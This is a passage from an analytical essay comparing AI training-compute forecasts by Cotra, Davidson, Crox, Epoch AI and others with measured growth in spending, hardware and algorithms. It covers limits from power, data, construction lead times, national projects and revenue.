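Cotra's assumption looks weakest for the growth rate after 2025. She assumed that spending would double every two years, or grow 1.41-fold a year, but the measured rate is 2.4-fold or more. The table combines spending growth with the other two inputs. Crox treated longer training runs as a separate factor, but Cotra's forecast was for the cost of the whole run, so the table counts them as spending. The figure for compute per dollar is the measured 3.6-fold growth of compute divided by 2.4.

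| Yearly growth | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured | Part of the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | 1.41-fold | 2.4-fold | 35% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.32-fold | 1.5-fold | 9% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 56% |
| All three multiplied | 2.4-fold | 10.8-fold | 100% |

The largest error was about algorithms, but spending accounts for more than a third of the gap. Alexander gives a total of 3.6-fold a year for Cotra and Davidson, which is higher than Cotra's inputs for this period give. That figure equals the measured growth of compute alone, so it may be a mistake.

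However, the two columns of the table describe different periods. The measurements cover the years up to 2025, when spending grew more slowly than the fourfold a year Cotra expected. She expected the slowdown to begin after that, and there has been little time to test this. For the end of 2026, she forecast a training run costing about $2 billion, which is within the $1.8 billion to $3.2 billion range given by extrapolating from Grok 4 at the measured rates. The gap is much larger at the start of 2030, when her forecast is $5.7 billion and the measured rates would give $25 billion to $137 billion.

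Other spending has not slowed as Cotra assumed it would. The five companies' capital expenditure was set to double in 2026, and OpenAI's compute bill was set to triple. For 2027, though, Wachter and Wachter's estimates imply growth of 44%, almost exactly Cotra's rate.

Cotra's slow growth rate for spending also had little influence on her median date, because spending reaches the cap of 1% of GDP well before 2052 at either her rate or the measured one. Between 2025 and 2052, her inputs raise effective compute by about nine orders of magnitude. With the measured rate for algorithms, that increase would be complete in 2037, and using the measured growth in spending as well would bring the date forward only to 2036. Alexander was therefore right that algorithms explain most of the error in the date, even though Cotra's growth rate for spending was not especially close.

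## Spending limits in forecasts made since 2023

At the measured growth rates, the cost of one training run would reach Carey's ceilings between 2028 and 2032, seven to ten years later than Carey calculated. Newer forecasts therefore tend to predict a slowdown around 2030. They also give more weight to limits that more spending can't quickly remove, such as the supply of chips and the time it takes to build power plants.

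### Davidson's limit on the share of the world's chips

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, builds on Cotra's forecast. Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to 100%. He calculates the cost of the largest training run by multiplying the world's spending on compute by the share of that compute that the run uses.

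In the model, investment in AI speeds up when companies and governments "wake up" to its value, which happens once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, although a footnote gives 3%. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* values that 6% at about $3 trillion a year.

After that, world spending on compute doubles every three years. Davidson based this guess on recent chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in wartime. The share going to the largest training run grows faster. The report gives the share's growth both as threefold a year and as 72% a year, which do not match. Davidson's rates are continuous, so 72% means a factor of e^0.72, or 2.05. A yearly doubling also fits the rest of the report, where effective compute grows 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and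 0.4 afterwards, since the difference of 0.3 is a factor of two.

Together, the two factors make the largest run about 2.6 times as expensive each year, close to the measured growth. Once the largest run uses about 10% of the world's compute, its cost can grow only as fast as total spending on compute, by 26% a year, until a run costs 1% of world GDP. That was about $1 trillion in 2023, four times Cotra's cap. In Davidson's simulations, AGI usually arrives before any run costs that much, so the 10% limit matters more than the GDP limit.

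Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate that spending on the largest training runs has grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. They assume growth of only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year once AI can automate a fifth of all tasks, because budgets or chips may run short. Other spending speeds up at that point. For example, growth in chip research investment rises from 4% to 17% a year.

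In 2023 Davidson thought the share of the world's AI chips used for a single training run could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but expected only 10- to 100-fold growth to remain by 2030. Much of the growth possible in 2023 has already happened. Training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours. If xAI trained it over three months, the company used about 112,000 H100s at a time, or 0.7% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025. The share can grow another 14-fold before it reaches 10%, which would take just under four years at Davidson's rate.

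The spending assumptions have a modest effect on the forecast date of AGI. Davidson's median is 2043 when he uses Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, ten years earlier than the median in her model. Davidson attributes about six years of the change to AI speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in training budgets.

Davidson set spending to rise and did not model investors comparing the cost of a training run with its likely profit. Davidson's report lists this among its limitations.

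### Crox's slowdown around 2030

In February 2025 Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates. Compute for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and spending on them about 2.5-fold a year. The faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the model's date for AI that could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Including this estimate moved the date to late 2028.

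Crox thought compute could keep growing at this pace until around 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to train the next generation of models, and about as much again to serve them to users. Crox considered a total approaching $1 trillion unlikely unless AGI looked very close.

Crox used a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden stop. In the central scenario, compute growth falls from fourfold a year to 3.25-fold for the models of 2025, threefold in 2027, 2.75-fold in 2028 and 2.5-fold in 2030. Algorithmic progress slows half as sharply, in case the supply of good researchers stops growing as fast. The table fills in the missing years and compares the largest run's compute in this scenario with its compute under steady fourfold annual growth, both indexed to 1 at the end of 2024.

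| End of year | Fourfold growth | Crox's slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16 | 10 | 4 months |
| 2028 | 256 | 84 | 10 months |
| 2030 | 4,096 | 550 | 17 months |

The slowdown therefore has little effect on the central scenario, in which AI can automate everything by the end of 2028. It matters more in the conservative scenario, where compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s and full automation comes around 2035. That scenario also assumes slower algorithmic progress and a much higher compute requirement, so the spending slowdown explains only part of the later date.

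In Crox's central scenario, companies train the models of 2027 in data centers that cost about $10 billion. Crox later accepted in a comment that the real cost would be much higher. Crox had assumed that a training run takes perhaps half of a company's compute budget, but GPT-4.5 took about 5% of OpenAI's. Crox conceded that the modeling therefore couldn't show that companies could afford the scenario.

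### Power, data and construction time

Electricity supply would limit training runs even if spending did not. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates that data center sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were then discussing for 2030, could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 20 to 600 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the lower figure in mid-2027 and the upper one in mid-2029.

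Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in compute, but this cannot continue for long. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A run of more than about nine months is probably wasteful, and if the trend continues, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies add chips faster.

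Text may run short at about the same time. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that the most efficient models may soon need about 240 tokens of text for each parameter, compared with the 20 suggested by an older rule. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, but Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, held only about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss. Even if all of Common Crawl were usable, five passes would provide enough text for a run of about 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which the fivefold trend reaches in early 2028. Synthetic data could delay this limit.

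Longer construction times could slow spending. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that investors will wait to see what each system earns before deciding whether to pay for a larger one, rather than commit a trillion dollars at once. These waits will grow because larger systems take longer to build.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
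|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, the lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and at its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, the total would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

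A simple version of the calculation gives the same date. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 successive 2.2-fold increases. If the first takes a year and each later one takes four months longer than the one before, the total is 9.3 years, ending in late 2034. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months to the lead time. In that case, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in early 2032.

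Spending has sped up since then, and OpenAI plans to triple its compute bill in 2026. This counts somewhat against the forecast, but the longest delays would come with steps that nobody has taken yet. The forecast is also about a company's total compute, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of that total.

The supply of new chips is already growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI can outgrow the industry only by taking chips that others would have used. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and would have about 80% within five years if they quadrupled their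 compute every year while the total tripled.

After that, the total itself would have to quadruple every year. Even with cheaper chips, the industry's capital expenditure would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling alone would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, a quarter of today's US GDP. So the spending-limit argument still works at the slower growth rate, but it now applies to the whole industry's budget instead of the cost of a single run.

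### How far a slowdown would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organization that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

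They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The exponent on *A* allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Assuming that training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, this gives:

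growth of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so ε must have been roughly constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon. With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as research compute, measured in orders of magnitude a year.

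Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and held the growth rate constant after 2030. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them takes place after growth has slowed. If growth halved in 2028, for example, a milestone due in 2030 would come two years late and one due in 2034 would come six years late.

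The evidence for a constant ε is limited to two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained with the same methods. A single slope fits their results well, but the gains seem to shrink somewhat for the largest models. If that continues, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The biggest assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still slows growth in the time horizon by 45%, rather than 50%. But the assumption also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AIs that do research improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson put the chance of a temporary one at about 65%. If one begins before spending slows, a limit on compute may cause little delay.

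### What a national project could buy

A government could try to avoid the slowdown by paying for compute itself. In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated what the United States could train if it pooled the country's AI chips and matched the spending of the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a share of GDP. At Epoch AI's 0.8% for Apollo, the budget is $244 billion a year. Three years of that would buy enough hardware for a run of:

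$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the fraction of the money spent on hardware, and the bracket accounts for three years in which a dollar buys 30% more computing speed each year. An H100 performs 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second for each dollar it costs. The training run lasts 100 days at 40% of the chips' peak speed, and using numbers with fewer bits doubles that speed. Spending 0.4% of GDP, as the Manhattan Project did, would buy half as much compute, which is a difference of six months if compute grows fourfold a year.

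Epoch AI's other estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. If one project took over all the Nvidia computing power in the country, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Epoch AI calculates that these could perform 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but at the speed and utilization used in the first calculation they would perform 1.9 × 10^29. The lower figure is close to the post's headline result of 2 × 10^29, which is about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and two years ahead of the fourfold trend.

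The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts for the project's power looks too low. At the H100's efficiency, 27 million chips would draw about 38 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that efficiency improves 40% a year, which would lower the total to between 14 and 19 gigawatts after two or three years. The rest of the reduction seems to come from multiplying by the 40% utilization, but a chip working at 40% of its peak speed still uses far more than 40% of its peak power. The project would then need about twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that Epoch AI counted on for 2027, so power could delay it even if the chips were available.

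Epoch AI did not predict or recommend such a project. It warned that a war over Taiwan, one possible reason to start the project, could cut off the supply of chips, and that heavy government buying could push up prices. Developers also have to test their methods at intermediate sizes before a run hundreds of times larger than the last, and more money may not shorten that testing.

Government money would also matter less now, because the five largest private builders planned to spend about three times as large a share of GDP in 2026 as the 0.8% spent on Apollo. A national project's main advantage would be putting the chips under one developer. Epoch AI thought this would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

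### Can revenue raise the ceiling?

The main objection to any fixed spending limit is that AI can generate the money to exceed it. In 2018, Carey allowed for an extreme case in which very powerful AI made the economy grow tenfold a year. Davidson's model includes a milder case, in which AI raises GDP and training budgets rise with it.

Revenue has grown fast enough to make the objection serious. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and passed $47 billion by May 2026. If a company's spending ceiling is a fixed share of its revenue and revenue triples every year, the ceiling rises almost as fast as the cost of training. Even if training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the faster of the measured rates,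 they would take 15 years to grow tenfold relative to revenue.

Lenders have been willing to finance compute ahead of revenue. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers. The companies behind the chip loan want to support more than 20 gigawatts of such projects through 2028. At the same price, the chips alone would cost about $700 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

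However, most of this money depends on other companies' credit. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the chip loan, and Google supports the data center leases. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for the chips without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The rate is higher partly because the guaranteed lenders are repaid first, but it also shows that investors see a real risk that Anthropic won't pay. Broadcom and Google profit from selling AI hardware, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time.

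The largest technology companies now have little spare cash flow for further building. The Information, which held a panel with executives of three smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, reports that capital is becoming a tighter limit than chips. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centers could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Meeting that demand would cost $7.8 trillion at the $50 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's chief executive has estimated. The smaller companies may find it harder to borrow than Anthropic, which has suppliers willing to guarantee its debts, so both accounts could be right.

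Revenue growth also has a limit. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling each year from $40 billion in August 2026, it would pass 1% of US GDP in mid-2028 and equal all of GDP in 2032. Well before then, OpenAI would have to take most of its new revenue from other businesses, or AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster. Rising revenue can therefore justify several more years of rapid growth in training budgets, but continuing that growth far into the 2030s would require something close to Carey's exception.
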